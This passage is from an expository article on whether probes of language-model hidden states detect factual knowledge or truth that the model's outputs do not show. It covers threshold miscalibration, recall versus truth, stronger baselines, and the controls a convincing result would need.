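An answer with a probability of 0.003 has only a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, so most of these answers probably had lower probabilities. Luck is also unlikely to explain the probe's success. For questions about spouses, the published counts imply an average of more than 200 different wrong answers per question, and a random ranking would put the right answer above 200 wrong ones only about 0.5% of the time.

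### Was the comparison fair?

The definition averages over wordings, but the study used only one wording per question because scoring so many answers already took a lot of computation. It therefore tested only whether a fact was hidden under that wording, and a fact that seems hidden might come out under another.

The probe also trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the output scores came straight from the model, so some of the gap may reflect the training. A fairer test would fit the output scores to those questions too, for instance by learning how to combine them. The study also didn't include a score such as PMI, which corrects for how common an answer is.

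Another reason for doubt is that the correct and wrong training examples were produced differently. Each correct one was a greedy answer that matched the reference answer exactly, while each wrong one was sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes unusual text more likely. A probe could therefore learn that tidy, standard names tend to be right, which would help it pick out a reference answer that the researchers had added themselves. Training a second probe on the answers without the questions would show how much such clues help.

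The practical benefit of the probe was small. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. When the reference answer was always among the candidates, accuracy with the probe reached 32.0%, but a real user would not have the reference answer.

### A misplaced threshold

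A model's answers may not show information that its output contains. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance, even for logical structures the probe had not been trained on.

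The researchers then looked at the model's own preference for "YES", measured as a margin:

margin = logit of "YES" − logit of "NO"

The model outputs "YES" whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5 and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3. The model outputs "YES" for all four, although moving the threshold from 0 to 4.5 would make every answer right. Similarly, the real margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero but still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887.

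| Model size | Accuracy when limited to "YES" or "NO" | Accuracy with a fitted threshold | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 92.3% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 94.3% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

Fitting one number, the threshold, therefore recovered most of what the smallest model seemed to hold but not show in its output. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.4%. Estimating the threshold from meaningless text, a method testers use to calibrate answer letters, gave an accuracy of only 55.9%.

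The probe's remaining advantage over the margin was small but statistically significant in the larger models. The advantage was greater, at 0.118, in a task that involved following short paths on a grid, which the smallest model could only partly solve. On longer paths, both the probe and the margin were close to chance.

These tasks test reasoning from information in the prompt, so they don't show how often a misplaced threshold hides a stored fact. A misplaced threshold also can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers to one question, and adding the same amount to all their scores doesn't change that order. In tests of factual recall, too, the baseline for a probe should be the best information available in the output, not just the answer the model writes.

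Villuri and colleagues also looked at conclusions that models wrote themselves. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. These models often failed by writing fragments, so the errors were easy to see without a probe.

### Recall or truth?

A probe that predicts errors may be detecting whether the model has recalled anything, true or false. Llama 3 might complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago" because it links Obama with Chicago. The same link could lead it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is false. For an unknown person such as "Brenda Johnston", it may name a city without using any such link.

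Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted the errors of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by how much the prediction depended on the subject. They stopped each model from reading the subject and measured how much its prediction changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. Llama made 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others.

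The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from Llama's correct answers, measured by AUC.

| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

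The probes could detect when the model was naming a city more or less at random, but had trouble distinguishing true recall from false. This contrast comes partly from the sorting, since the researchers defined the groups by how much the model relied on the subject. But changing other internal states, which played no part in the sorting, produced the same pattern.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect recall, not truth. Their figures are also consistent with a modest hidden signal. For the associated errors, the answer's probability did no better than chance, while the best probe scored 0.69. But as in *Inside-Out*, only the probe was trained on labelled examples.

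Associated errors made up about 29% of Llama's errors on the most popular subjects but about 1% of its errors on the least popular. A probe that performs well on obscure subjects may therefore miss many errors about famous ones.

### Does the signal belong to the model?

If a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly only detects that the question is easy, another model's hidden states should work just as well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on the question alone, using either the model's own hidden states or those of a different model given the same question. On three sets of factual questions, Gemma 2 9B's own states had a clear advantage, but for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, another model's states worked about as well.

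However, the three models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed will usually be right about Llama too. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, each model's own states predicted its success better than the other model's states did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage in AUC was small, between 0.015 and 0.034, and did not appear in mathematics.

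This is evidence that hidden states contain some information specific to the model's own recall of facts. It doesn't show that the output lacks this information, because the study didn't compare the probes with the model's answer probabilities. Hidden states could also contain information about whether an answer will be right without containing the answer itself.

### Harder statements and stronger baselines

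Some of the false statements in Azaria and Mitchell's experiment were ones a model would be unlikely to write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." Servedio and colleagues replaced them with false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. The classifier's accuracy on Llama 2 fell from 83% to between 74% and 77%, depending on which statements it was trained on. This is still well above chance, so implausible wording explains only part of the original accuracy.

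They then tested the classifier on answers that the models had written to trivia questions, using only questions that a model got right about half the time. Average accuracy was between 55% and 60% for both Llama 2 7B and OPT 6.7B, which are old models. This test is more realistic but very hard, because a model that is right half the time may have no settled knowledge of the fact for a probe to detect.

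Two studies from late 2026 measured how much hidden states add to information a tester already has. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the prompt, which was within the noise. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to output signals raised the AUC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama. The gains were 0.004 or less on a task about whether identifiers exist, but the output signals alone were already close to a perfect score, which left little room for improvement.

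### What a convincing result needs

Each of these objections suggests a control.

| Other explanation for a probe's success | Control |
|---|---|
| It learned the facts from its training questions | Use different people, companies and other names in the training and test questions |
| Right answers look different from wrong ones | Train another probe on the answers without the questions |
| Only the probe had labelled examples | Fit the output scores, including any threshold, to the same examples |
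| The prompt kept the model from answering | Try several wordings, worked examples, lettered options and thinking |
| It detects easy questions | Rank answers to the same question, and try another model's hidden states |
| The tester happened to pick the best layer | Choose the layer using separate questions |

Gekhman and colleagues used different facts in their training and test questions, ranked answers within each question, and chose the layer using a separate set of questions. Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold and tested a probe given only the conclusions, without the premises. Its AUC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the full input. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. None of the studies described here applies all six controls to factual questions.

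A tester can also run the probe on facts the model cannot have learned, such as events after its training. If the probe still ranks the right answers first, it must be relying on clues in the answers or on an inference from something else the model has stored.

### Readable but unused

Even with every control in place, a probe can read information that the model does not use to answer. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The model writes "yes" whenever the first is positive, and the second is positive exactly when the statement is true. A probe that reads the second number is always right, but changing that number would not change the model's answer.

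Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so such a mismatch can arise in many more ways. In the smallest model Villuri and colleagues tested, the combination of numbers that decides between "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions only 75% as well as the probe's combination did. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the two combinations worked equally well.

A probe may also compute something that the model never does. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear probe trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the advantage was clearest for less common statistics. But if a hidden state for a region reflects how urban it is and which industries it has, the probe can combine these into an estimate of income. The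 language model would then have stored clues to the region's income, but not necessarily the figure itself.

A researcher can test whether a model uses the information by shifting the model's hidden states in the direction the probe reads and checking whether its answers change as predicted. A shift of the same size in a random direction serves as a control. Ashuach and colleagues propose such a test for their signal, and Villuri and colleagues describe their probes as only correlational. The shifts should be small, because a large one can put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, where its answers may be poor evidence of how it normally recalls a fact.
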